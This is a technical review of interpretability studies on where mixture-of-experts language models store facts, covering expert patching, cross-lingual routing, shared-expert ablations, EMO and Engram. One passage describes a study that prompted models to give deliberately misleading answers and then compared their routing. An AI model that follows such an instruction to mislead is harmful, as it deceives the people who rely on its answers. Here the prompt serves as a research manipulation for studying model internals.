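These effects are small compared with the damage from the noise, which lowered the logit difference by 5.70 on average and so divided the odds of the true answer against the foil by about 300. Restoring expert 69 multiplied those odds by 1.6, and restoring the whole layer multiplied them by 2.5. Restoring the expert raised the true answer's probability on 67.2% of prompts but never made it the model's top prediction. Restoring one late layer was unlikely to do that, because the residual stream still holds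 the noised output of all the earlier layers.

Several controls test whether the advantage of expert 69 has a simpler explanation:

| Comparison | Expert 69's rescue | Control's rescue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other active experts in the layer | +0.463 | +0.063 | +0.400 |
| Active expert with the closest routing weight | +0.513 | +0.054 | +0.459 |
| Same pair, patches scaled to equal length | +0.239 | +0.051 | +0.188 |
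| Expert 69's patch from a different fact | +0.463 | −0.032 | +0.495 |

The second row counts against routing weight as the explanation, because an expert with a similar weight had little effect. (Its figure for expert 69 is higher because it covers only the 116 prompts where the expert was active.)

Patch length explains more of the advantage. Shortening the longer patch in each pair to match the shorter one cut expert 69's rescue by more than half and hardly changed the control's, so expert 69 must usually have had the longer patch. The remaining difference of 0.188 comes from the patch's direction. The extra length still reflects a real and large change in this expert's contribution when the model can no longer identify the subject.

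Patching in expert 69's clean output helped only when the output came from the same fact, which rules out a generic benefit from bringing the disturbed network closer to its normal state. The patch acted mainly on the true answer, raising its logit by 0.394 and lowering the foil's by 0.069.

Expert 69 ranked first under all 25 combinations of five random splits and five versions of the 64-prompt threshold, and again when the researchers held out whole types of relation from the search. The results were more sensitive to the strength of the noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that such results can depend heavily on it, because a model may still recover the answer if the noise is slightly too weak. At a third of the usual strength, the noise lowered the logit difference by only 1.26, and expert 69's rescue was 0.098. At two, three and four times the embeddings' standard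 deviation, the rescue stayed between 0.406 and 0.478.

### A pair of experts in Mixtral

For Mixtral, the search selected layer 19, which had a rescue of 0.457 on the validation prompts. Layer 21 had a slightly higher rescue on the same prompts, 0.496, so the effect is better attributed to a band of middle layers than to any single layer. Within layer 19, the search selected expert 6, which had a rescue of only 0.099 and a specificity of −0.175, with an interval from −0.284 to −0.072.

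The negative figure overstates how poorly expert 6 did when it ran. The router left it out on 45 of the 128 validation prompts, so its effect there was counted as zero. On the other 83, it rescued 0.081 less than the second active expert, and the interval for the difference included zero. The 45 prompts therefore account for about 70% of the shortfall. With patches of equal length, the difference on the 83 prompts was 0.062, and the interval narrowly excluded zero. Expert 6 was clearly not special, but the evidence that it was worse than the other active expert is weak.

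Lu and colleagues then patched both of the experts that the router had selected in the clean run. Together they had a rescue of 0.461, about the same as the whole layer. The two values have to be close, because those two experts make up the layer's entire clean output. A comparison with other pairs is more informative. On average, the selected pair's rescue was 0.303 higher than that of eight randomly chosen pairs from the same layer.

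Much of that margin also follows from how the comparison works. Eight experts form 28 pairs. Of the 27 alternatives to the selected pair, 15 contain neither selected expert and 12 contain one. An expert that was inactive in the clean run has no clean contribution to restore. If such experts had no effect and the effects of the two selected experts added, an average alternative pair would have a rescue of about 0.10, which is about 0.36 lower than the selected pair's. The measured margin of 0.303 is therefore no larger than we would expect just from which experts ran.

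A stricter comparison uses the 70 prompts where the noise changed the router's choice and draws the alternative pairs only from experts that ran in at least one of the two runs. The selected pair still outperformed the alternatives by 0.176, but each alternative leaves out at least one expert from the clean run. Lu and colleagues note that these results don't show that the two experts' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

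They describe the effect in Mixtral as specific to the set of selected experts rather than to one expert. But an average over prompts can't show how much each of the two experts contributes to any one fact. Both may contribute about equally to each fact, or one may contribute most, with that expert varying from fact to fact. The results for separate relations hint at such variation. Expert 6 beat its controls by 0.206 on people's native languages (12 prompts) but trailed them by 0.562 on genres (9 prompts).

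A single expert stands out in Qwen3, even though it runs eight experts at once, but not in Mixtral, which runs two. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 small experts can take on narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the claim about Qwen3 in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's output down into many separate features, and calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest routing weight on a token averaged 0.231, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51.2% of the experts' positive contributions to it. One expert can therefore dominate a feature while holding less than a quarter of the routing weight.

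Qwen3 and Mixtral differ in training data, tokenizer and design, and the filters kept different prompts for each, so the number of experts is only one possible cause of any difference in their results.

### A store of facts or a handler of place names

Expert 69 was active on 116 of the 128 validation prompts, but its effect depended strongly on the kind of fact:

| Relation | Validation prompts | Average rescue by expert 69 |
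|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | +1.387 |
| Administrative region | 6 | +1.240 |
| Country | 6 | +1.073 |
| Headquarters | 5 | +1.012 |
| Citizenship | 9 | +0.826 |
| Native language | 12 | +0.427 |
| Continent | 6 | +0.292 |
| Language used | 6 | +0.198 |
| Playing position in a sport | 6 | +0.042 |
| Genre | 7 | +0.018 |

The answers to the first five relations are all places. Those relations make up 31 of the 128 prompts but account for 56% of the expert's total rescue. Each row is based on a handful of prompts, so the exact order means little, but the gap between places and genres is large. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar theme in expert 93 of layer 30, which mainly drives features related to geography and weather.

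Raising the logits of all place names equally would not change the logit difference, so the patch must carry some information about which place is right.

That information need not come from expert 69's own parameters. An earlier layer might retrieve "Virginia" and attention might carry it to the final position, where expert 69 only raises the logit for the name of whichever place is represented there. The expert would then have a large, fact-matched effect on many geographical prompts, as the neuron does in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, without storing where any road is. A patch from another fact would fail only because that fact usually has a different answer.

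A variation on that control could help separate the two explanations. The experimenters could apply expert 69's patch from one fact to another with the same answer but an unrelated subject, such as from a French museum's location to a French politician's citizenship. If the patch also works on the second fact, the expert is handling "France" as an answer. If it works only with its original subject, the case for stored facts is stronger.

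The foil also limits what we can conclude from a rescue. A model could prefer "Virginia" to "Milan" using only the information that the road is American. A foil such as "Maryland" would test whether the patch identifies the state. Requiring single-token answers also narrows the sample, because tokenizers tend to split rare names into pieces. The places in the study are therefore likely to be well known, and the results may not hold for the kind of rare facts that Counterfactual Routing is meant to recover.

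The most serious gap is that the tracing covers only the final position. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing on four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It found one important site at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, where feed-forward networks contributed most, and another at the answer position in the upper layers, where attention contributed most. Saynova and colleagues located exact recall in GPT-2 XL at a site like the first. Expert 69 acts in the upper layers at the answer position, so the model may have already retrieved the fact by then. Restoring expert contributions at the subject's last token, layer by layer, would show whether other experts retrieve it.

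## Finding a fact's experts from answers in many languages

Lu and colleagues added noise to a prompt to make the model lose a fact. Models also fail without added noise, and the same model often answers a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (March 2026), Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn used these failures to search for a fact's experts. They compared a model's routing in the languages where it succeeded with its routing in those where it failed, removed the experts whose use differed, and asked the question again. Removing about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts eliminated over 40% of the correct answers, compared with about 7% when the removed experts had been chosen for a different question.

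### From one question to a set of experts

The questions come from three collections. ECLeKTic has 383 questions in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. MultiLoKo has 250 questions in 31 languages, and the prehistory part of Global MMLU supplies 150 in 42 languages, rewritten in short-answer form. The researchers tested an instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both models select eight of 128 routed experts per layer.

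The paper's illustration uses a question about which species is most typically associated with first making and using stone tools. The model answers correctly in Romanian, with "Homo habilis". In English it answers "Hominins". Its Arabic and Bengali answers mean "prehistoric man" and "ancient humans", and its Polish answer is the Palaeolithic.

For each language, Bandarkar and colleagues averaged every expert's routing weight over all the tokens of the question and answer, counting zero wherever the router did not select the expert. They then subtracted the expert's average weight across the whole dataset in that language. Suppose the model also answers correctly in Spanish and Italian. One expert's weights might look like this (the numbers are invented):

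| Language | Answer | Weight on this question | Usual weight in this language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | right | 0.026 | 0.006 | +0.020 |
| Spanish | right | 0.023 | 0.008 | +0.015 |
| Italian | right | 0.019 | 0.007 | +0.012 |
| English | wrong | 0.013 | 0.009 | +0.004 |
| Polish | wrong | 0.008 | 0.006 | +0.002 |
| Bengali | wrong | 0.020 | 0.021 | −0.001 |
| Arabic | wrong | 0.009 | 0.012 | −0.003 |

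The Mann-Whitney test pairs each right language with each wrong one and counts how often the right one has the larger difference. Here it does in all 12 pairs. If the expert's weight were unrelated to correctness, any three of the seven languages would be equally likely to rank highest. There are 35 ways to choose three, so the chance of this result is 1/35, or 0.029, and the expert passes at the 0.05 level. If one pair were reversed, the *p*-value would be 0.057 and the expert would fail.

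The test uses only ranks, so a tiny difference can pass it, and the expert must also clear a magnitude threshold. The median difference is 0.015 in the right languages and 0.0005 in the wrong ones, a gap of 0.0145. The threshold was 0.01 for one model and 0.005 for the other, although the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which model had which. This expert would pass either threshold. Even the smaller one is substantial compared with the average expert's weight of 0.008.

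The threshold matters because the search covers about 4,500 experts for each question. At the 0.05 level, about 225 of them would pass the Mann-Whitney test by chance alone. The paper doesn't estimate how many chance findings meet the threshold.

If more than 25 experts remain, the researchers rank them by both the test statistic and the size of the gap and keep the top 25. They say only a minority of questions need this cap, but it probably applied to most prehistory questions, where the average number of experts selected was 24.0 for GLM and 22.8 for Qwen3. They also tried caps up to 65 for GLM on MultiLoKo, and the ablation results changed little.

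### Filters against generic experts

An expert could pass these tests because it helps with a language or with answering questions in general. Subtracting each language's average is one of three precautions against this. In the example, the expert's raw weight is higher in Bengali, where the answer was wrong, than in Italian, where it was right. Without the subtraction, the expert would have failed the test because the model uses it heavily for all Bengali text.

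The subtraction removes only what is constant within a language. Romanian, Spanish and Italian are related, and an expert that handles Latin-derived scientific words might receive extra weight in all three on a question about early humans. The test treats the three languages as independent observations, but the extra weight may have a single cause. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that models perform better in languages whose middle-layer routing is similar to that of English. Some selected experts could therefore reflect English-like processing of a topic, which merely accompanies right answers.

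A second filter drops the first and last six layers of Qwen3 and the first and last five MoE layers of GLM. *Multilingual Routing* found language-specific routing at both ends of the network and similar routing across languages in the middle. Wang, Adel and colleagues, in *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), also place the change to language-specific processing in the final layers. In Qwen3, the filter excludes the super experts and layer 44, where Lu and colleagues found expert 69.

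Finally, the researchers blacklist any expert that ranks in the top 1% by weight for more than 5% of the questions in a dataset. This removes about 5% of all experts, but it can miss generic experts with a modest average weight.

### Removing the selected experts

To test the selection, Bandarkar and colleagues disabled all of a question's experts together, letting other experts fill their slots, and asked the question again in every language. They ran two controls. One removed the same number of random experts from the searched layers, and the other removed the experts selected for another question. The three middle columns give the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

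| Model and dataset | Questions | Experts selected per question | Own experts removed | Another question's experts removed | Random experts removed | Questions lost in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, ECLeKTic | 134 | 21.9 | 43.7% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 24 (18%) |
| GLM, MultiLoKo | 125 | 15.2 | 50.1% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 28 (22%) |
| GLM, prehistory | 122 | 24.0 | 47.5% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 17 (14%) |
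| **GLM, all** | 381 | 20.4 | 48.0% | 7.3% | 5.0% | 69 (18%) |
| Qwen3, ECLeKTic | 99 | 16.9 | 33.2% | 7.0% | 6.1% | 14 (14%) |
| Qwen3, MultiLoKo | 102 | 9.1 | 34.5% | 7.3% | 2.9% | 10 (10%) |
| Qwen3, prehistory | 124 | 22.8 | 37.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14 (11%) |
| **Qwen3, all** | 325 | 16.7 | 35.5% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 38 (12%) |

The figure of over 40% holds for GLM and for the two models pooled (43%), but not for Qwen3 alone. Qwen3 had fewer experts removed per question, which may explain some of the difference.

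Some wrong answers became right as well. The researchers report this as a share of the originally wrong answers, which were more numerous, so converting the rates into approximate counts makes the two directions easier to compare:

| Experts removed | GLM: answers lost | GLM: answers gained | Qwen3: answers lost | Qwen3: answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 1,820 (48.0%) | 270 (3.9%) | 900 (35.5%) | 240 (3.4%) |
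| Another question's | 280 (7.3%) | 260 (3.8%) | 190 (7.4%) | 260 (3.7%) |
| Random | 190 (5.0%) | 270 (3.9%) | 110 (4.4%) | 220 (3.2%) |

In the controls, removing the wrong experts changed some answers but did no overall harm to accuracy on these questions, because gains roughly balanced or exceeded losses. This makes the result for a question's own experts more impressive than it looks from the loss rates alone.

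The last column of the larger table is harder to interpret. A prehistory question can be included even if the model answers it correctly in only one of 42 languages, and in that case a single changed answer counts as losing it "in every language". The paper gives no control figure for this measure.

### What shuffled questions can rule out

Removing random experts tests whether the model can tolerate losing this many. The shuffled questions are a stricter control because the experts removed went through the same selection. If the method mostly found experts that support question answering in general, removing those chosen for the stone-tools question would also damage answers about other subjects. It damaged those answers only slightly more than removing random experts did.

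Averaged over many pairs of questions, this result is a double dissociation between facts, so general damage to the network can't explain it. The other questions also require grammar and formatting, so the result is good evidence that a question's experts are not essential to the processing that short answers share. It doesn't test whether those experts matter for grammar in longer text.

The prehistory results suggest that the experts are even more specialized. If the shuffling stayed within each dataset, as the separate columns imply, each question was paired with another about prehistory, yet GLM lost only 8.0% of its answers. Removing an expert for prehistory as a whole would have caused a larger loss. The result doesn't rule out an expert for the names of early human species, because few of the other questions would need it. Pairing the stone-tools question with others about *Homo habilis*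 would be a closer test.

Neither control compares a question's own experts with others that are equally active on that question. The method selects experts that carry more weight than usual on the question, while another question's experts may hardly run there, so removing them disturbs the computation less. The large effect could partly come from removing more of the active computation.

Shuffling the labels instead of the questions would address this. The experimenters could keep the stone-tools question, assign "right" and "wrong" to its languages at random, and select the same number of experts as before. Those experts would be active on the same question but not systematically linked to answering it correctly. If removing them did much less damage than removing the original experts, the case for experts specific to the fact would be considerably stronger.

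### A group of experts, not one

Routing patterns show which experts are correlated with a fact, and disabling those experts tests whether they affect its recall. Because the test disables the whole group at once, it doesn't show that any particular expert matters. One expert might account for the entire effect, or several might be able to substitute for one another. Some experts might also have been selected by chance and contribute nothing. Restoring one expert at a time while the rest stay disabled would help to distinguish these cases.

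Bandarkar and colleagues report that most experts selected for a question are unique to it. Their totals make this doubtful across the three datasets combined. The search in GLM covered 4,480 experts before blacklisting, but the 381 questions produced about 7,800 selections, so the average expert was selected for at least 1.7 questions. The claim is more plausible within a single dataset. The researchers themselves suggest that one expert may hold several unrelated facts, which would explain why ablating the shuffled experts did slightly more harm than ablating random ones.

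They also tried raising the selected experts' router scores in all languages, but the model did not answer correctly more often. They attribute this to the experts still lacking the information that earlier layers would normally supply. The attempts were brief, but they count against a simple version of Hu and colleagues' dormant expert hypothesis, in which the model fails because the router neglects the right experts. They also state that their method cannot determine whether the experts store a fact or help to retrieve it in some other way.

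### Why an answer is wrong in one language

The method assumes that a right answer and a wrong one differ mainly in whether the model retrieved the fact, but a model can also retrieve a fact and fail to translate it. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined factual recall in six languages in Llama-3.2-3B, a dense model, by decoding the residual stream at each layer as if it were the last. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model did not translate it into the language of the question. An expert that differs between right and wrong languages might therefore help with translation rather than retrieval. The cross-lingual search reduces this risk by dropping the last six of Qwen3's 48 layers. Some risk remains because translation in Llama took place mainly in the last six of 28 layers, a larger share of the model.

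In the other 78.3% of failures, the English answer did not emerge either. Here too, the model may have failed to identify which relation the question was about. The word for the relation, such as "religion", reached the final position in 43.3% of English prompts at layer 16, but in only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. An expert that helps identify the relation would be needed to produce the answer but would not store it.

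Some failures may be due to chance. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, sampled ten answers per question from each of five large models. For about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, the average answer in other languages was practically indistinguishable from the average in the source language, though the answers varied more. When asked the founding year of the organisation Kreeda Bharti (1992), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years averaging 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years, at its default sampling temperature. At temperature zero, it always answered 1986.

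That example is relevant because Bandarkar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. Only 1 to 2% of answers changed between runs, but a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer may still have access to the fact. Their comparison may partly reflect differences in the model's confidence between languages.

Including the answer's tokens in the average creates another problem. The model writes "Homo habilis" only where it answers correctly, so an expert that responds to Latin species names would get more weight in those answers, but only after the model had begun the right name. Suppose this expert has a weight of 0.2 on three of 40 tokens and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.015, so the answer's tokens alone would put it over the magnitude threshold. Removing it could then spoil the answer by preventing the model from finishing the name. Selecting experts using only the question's tokens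 would avoid this.

To help separate recall from translation, the researchers asked each MultiLoKo question in eleven English wordings and repeated the selection and removal of experts. GLM lost 34.5% of its correct answers, compared with 50.1% when they used translations, and Qwen3 lost 18.2%, compared with 34.5%. Translation can't explain the losses in the English-only test. But Qwen3's loss was about half as large with paraphrases as with translations, even though the average number of experts was nearly the same, 9.4 compared with 9.1. The additional languages may have made the selection more accurate, or they may have added experts that matter for working across languages. The paper reports no shuffled-question control for the paraphrases.

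### Which facts, and who grades them

The method needs a mixture of right and wrong answers about the same fact across languages. A fact that the model knows in every language, as it may know the capital of France, gives no contrast. The researchers therefore excluded questions that a model answered correctly in every language, but the 783 questions were difficult, and this removed only nine for GLM and six for Qwen3. They also discarded questions that a model got wrong in every language, 292 for GLM and 358 for Qwen3. The success rates therefore describe facts that a model knows unreliably. Bandarkar and colleagues expect consistently known facts to have more redundant representations, which would make them harder to remove.

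Even among inconsistent questions, the search found no experts for 101 questions in GLM and 94 in Qwen3. For some of these, no expert could have passed the significance test. If a model answers an ECLeKTic question correctly in exactly one of 12 languages, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/12, or 0.083, which is too high to pass.

Qwen3-30B-A3B graded its own answers and GLM's whenever they did not exactly match a reference answer. The researchers checked its judgments by hand while tuning the grading instructions, but they assume the grader is less reliable in languages with little training data. Simple grading errors can't easily explain the results, because the same grader assessed the controls and the effect was larger for GLM than for Qwen3.

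Deciding what counts as wrong is a harder problem. "Hominins" is too vague for the stone-tools question, but it isn't false. If removing experts made answers less specific, the success rate would fall as much as if the model had forgotten the fact. In the paper's illustration, the Romanian answer changes to "Homo sapiens", which is a definite error, but we can't tell from the success rate how typical that is. Questions whose answer is a year would allow a cleaner check. Piratla and colleagues used the 18% of ECLeKTic questions that ask for one, extracting the year automatically and requiring an exact match.

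### Factual and false outputs

Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, also compared routing between right and wrong answers, but they produced the wrong ones with a system prompt telling the model that it had been trained to give incorrect answers and should mislead. The prompt cut accuracy on a validation set from 40.6% to 11.3%. They kept the questions that a model answered truthfully under the normal prompt and falsely under the misleading one, and counted how often the router selected each expert. In all the models they studied, including Mixtral and a Qwen MoE model, the counts for right and wrong answers differed most in the higher layers.

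Fang and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's output because the question stayed the same. But the system prompt changed, and a model that follows an instruction to mislead may still store the fact. The experts that differ could be involved in following the instruction or in writing different words, and the study didn't remove them to find out. Its method for reducing hallucinations improved accuracy on several benchmarks, but it sorts the last layer's experts by their confidence and agreement, not by how often they ran in truthful answers. The gains therefore don't show whether the experts favoured in truthful answers are necessary for recall.

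## Models designed to separate knowledge from common processing

Most of the experiments so far looked for a division between factual recall and generic processing in models not designed to have one. Some architectures encourage this division, either by reserving one expert for processing that all tokens need or by moving stored knowledge into a lookup table. Another design restricts each document to its own group of experts. If such a design works, ablating its parts should give clearer results than ablating experts in an ordinary model.

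### Switching off a shared expert

If every expert is routed, many of them have to learn the same common knowledge. A shared expert could hold it once and leave the others free to specialize. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *DeepSeekMoE* on a model with 2 billion parameters. Each of its MoE layers has one shared expert and 63 routed ones, of which the router selects seven.

Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert and ran an eighth routed expert in its place, keeping the amount of computation the same. The mean loss on The Pile rose from 1.808 to 2.414 nats, which raised perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2. Leaving the shared expert on and running only four routed experts raised the loss to roughly 1.87. They conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts don't have.

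Other results in the same paper make this doubtful. All the models below had the same training data:

| Model | Loss on The Pile, in nats |
|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, intact | 1.808 |
| GShard, an older MoE design of the same size with no shared expert | 1.867 |
| Dense model with a tenth of the parameters | 2.060 |
| DeepSeekMoE, shared expert off and an eighth routed expert on | 2.414 |

Removing the shared expert from a trained model raises its loss by 0.606 nats, whereas a model trained without one is only 0.059 nats worse than the intact model. The ablated model even does worse than a dense model a tenth of its size. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from the rest of the network having learned to rely on the shared expert. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can't show whether the shared expert was supplying facts or grammar.

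A model can handle common processing without a dedicated expert. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts and lets common abilities form among its routed ones. OLMoE has none either, and *Bridging Brains and Models* found that some of its routed experts seem to do a similar job. When the researchers impaired one expert at a time, four experts ranked among the 15 most important for both the semantic tasks and syntax, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. They left these four out of their group ablations, which makes the separation between meaning and syntax look cleaner than it is in the whole model.

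### Attributing facts to shared and routed experts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* that shared experts do general work, such as recognizing "Canada" as a country, and routed experts add the domain knowledge that leads to "Ottawa". They studied Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert in each layer, and OLMoE and Mixtral, which have none. The prompts covered 12 relations, including capitals, languages and birthplaces, but also antonyms, the colours of fruit and the first letter of a word.

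Their attribution score applies to single neurons. An expert's output is a sum of vectors, one from each of its neurons. For a neuron that writes the vector *v* in expert *j*, the score is

$$I(v) = \log p(x \mid u + g_j v) - \log p(x \mid u)$$

where *x* is the correct answer, *u* is the residual stream before the experts add to it, and $g_j$ is the routing weight. The probabilities come from decoding the residual stream directly, as if no more layers followed.

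This measures something different from ablation. In the four-expert example from the start, adding expert 1's contribution to the bare residual stream raises the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.45, but removing that contribution from the complete layer lowers the log-probability by 0.74. The effect is larger in the complete layer because expert 2's contribution pushes towards "Lyon" there. The score also leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. A neuron that identified Canada early on could be essential to the answer and still score close to zero, so the method is poorly suited to finding entity recognition.

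About 75 of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE belonged to shared experts. The shared expert is as wide as the four active routed experts combined, so its size alone would account for about 50. A high score means that a neuron pushes directly towards the answer, so the result is evidence that shared experts help to supply facts, the job that Li and colleagues assign to routed experts.

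The high-scoring neurons in the shared experts were also specific to a relation. The same neurons recurred across different countries' capitals, but the neurons for capitals and those for languages typically overlapped by less than 5%. Neurons that handled general processing should have recurred across relations.

Li and colleagues then ran Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its experts. They measured HIT@10, the share of prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens:

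| Experts running | HIT@10 |
|---|---|
| Shared and top four routed (normal) | 0.85 |
| Shared and top-ranked routed | 0.82 |
| Shared and second-ranked routed | 0.04 |
| Shared only | 0.03 |
| Top-ranked routed only | 0.00 |

The model needs both its shared and its routed experts. This is consistent with the claim that shared experts recognize the country and routed experts find its capital, but it would also happen if removing either group simply broke the network. Mixtral, which has no shared experts, scores zero with all its experts off. To support the claim, the paper would need to show that the model can still recognize countries with only its shared experts, for example by identifying Canada as a country while failing to name its capital, but it doesn't test this.

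The drop from 0.82 to 0.04 seems to conflict with the audit by Engmann and colleagues, in which removing the top-ranked expert from one layer of OLMoE did little harm on average. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues restricted all the layers at once, so the errors accumulated. In their experiment, OLMoE had a HIT@10 of only 0.15 to 0.19 when it ran a single expert.

### Blocking a relation's most-used experts

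In a further test, they blocked the ten routed experts that the router selected most often for each relation. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These are scores before and after:

| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
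| Language of a country | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Antonym | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| First letter of a word | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

The abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, but this seems to be a misreading of the fall to 0.76, which is a 24% drop. Qwen1.5-MoE therefore lost more than OLMoE on capitals, although the paper credits shared experts with protecting it. Qwen1.5-MoE lost less than OLMoE on the other relations in the table. But Mixtral, which has no shared experts, also held up well, so a model can resist this kind of damage without them.

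The pattern across relations also doesn't fit a store of geographical knowledge. Qwen1.5-MoE became much worse at capitals but hardly changed on languages and birthplaces. OLMoE's performance fell more on identifying a word's first letter, which requires no knowledge of the world, than on capitals.

Li and colleagues report no comparison with random experts, and they don't test one relation's experts on another relation. The second test would be especially useful because the groups of experts overlap. Expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE was among the five most-used experts for capitals, languages and birthplaces.

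The apparent importance of expert 59 also depends heavily on the choice of intervention. Suppressing an attention head that influences routing lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 29%, and forcing expert 59 to run recovered about half of that loss, bringing the score to 85% of its original value. But blocking the same expert in the intact model lowered the score on capitals only from 0.71 to 0.68.

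### Masking important neurons in MoE and dense models

*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li et al., AAAI 2026) applied the same kind of score to models at successive stages of training. It compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory, on 906 examples of the same 12 relations.

Importance became concentrated early in OLMoE. On average, 1% of its feed-forward neurons received 48.9% of the gains in importance between consecutive checkpoints, compared with 26.4% in OLMo. The most important 1% was also more stable in OLMoE, overlapping by 44.2% between consecutive checkpoints by the end of training, compared with 4.9% in OLMo.

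From these scores, we might expect OLMoE to be the more fragile of the two, but masking gave the opposite result:

| Masked | Fall in HIT@10, OLMoE | Fall in HIT@10, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most important attention heads | under 10% | about 50% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | about 35% | about 96% |

The result for attention heads is stronger than it looks, because ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total but only 1% of OLMo's. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that sparse models spread out their knowledge. The result for feed-forward neurons could also arise because masking a neuron in an MoE model doesn't affect tokens that the router sends to other experts. The two models differ in training as well as sparsity, since OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens, including more code and mathematics.

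The masks covered neurons and heads, not whole experts, so they don't identify an expert that matters for facts. The researchers classify only two of the 12 relations, capitals and languages, as factual. The comparison again shows that a high attribution score is a poor guide to which components a model can do without.

### Documents that share a group of experts

The Allen Institute for AI released EMO in May 2026. Wang, Bhagia and Min, in *EMO*, start from the observation that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, and they train the model to use a limited pool of experts for each document. If a document has *T* tokens and $p_t$ is the vector of router probabilities at token *t*, the pool is

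$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

which means the *d* experts with the highest average probability. Every token in the document selects its experts from that pool, and the layer rescales the probabilities within the pool to sum to one. The size *d* varies at random from document to document, between eight and all 127 routed experts. There is also one shared expert.

To test the result, the researchers removed all but a few experts and measured what the model could still do. For each of 16 subject areas in MMLU, they used a small set of example questions to find the experts with the highest average probability, then discarded the rest. They did the same for GSM8K. The ordinary MoE model in this table has the same architecture and training data (all figures are percentages, without fine-tuning):

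| Experts kept per layer | MMLU, EMO | MMLU, ordinary | GSM8K, EMO | GSM8K, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.4 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 30.8 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

EMO lost about one point on MMLU when only 25% of its experts were kept, and about three points when 12.5% were kept. The ordinary model lost more than ten points at 25%, and its score fell to chance at 12.5%.

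EMO was trained with expert pools of every size, so running without most of its experts is normal for it. Rescaling within a pool is also the same as removing experts with re-routing, so the ablation matches EMO's training rule. The damage to EMO is therefore a better measure of what the missing experts supplied than the damage to the ordinary model, which also includes the effect of running in an unfamiliar state. Familiarity can't fully explain EMO's tolerance of ablation, though, because its accuracy also fell to chance when the researchers kept only a small number of random experts.

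EMO separates subjects from one another rather than facts from grammar. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by how each model's router treated them. The ordinary model's groups included prepositions, possessives and forms of "to be", whereas EMO's included health, US politics, and film and music reviews. In a passage about abdominal exercises, the ordinary model grouped "your" with other possessives, while EMO grouped it with the rest of the passage.

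EMO's health experts must therefore handle much of the grammar of health articles, unless attention and the shared expert handle all of it. The GSM8K scores also suggest this, since 16 experts per layer were enough to write out solutions as well as the full model did. Removing the health experts might harm both the recall of medical facts and the writing of ordinary sentences about medicine. The ordinary model's groups may even be a better starting point for separating recall from grammar.

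Keeping only one group of experts tests whether that group is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, an experimenter would remove the health experts from the full model and test it on health and law, then do the same with the law experts. The researchers suggest switching off groups of experts, such as those for gambling or biomedicine, but as a future application.

### A lookup memory beside the experts

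DeepSeek's Engram takes stored knowledge out of the experts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added large tables of learned vectors to an MoE model, which looks them up by the last two or three tokens of the text. The phrase "Princess of Wales" fetches the same vectors wherever it occurs. Two matrices turn what the model fetches into a key *k* and a value *v*, and a gate controls how much of the value enters the residual stream *h*:

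$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h) \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{contribution} = \alpha v$$

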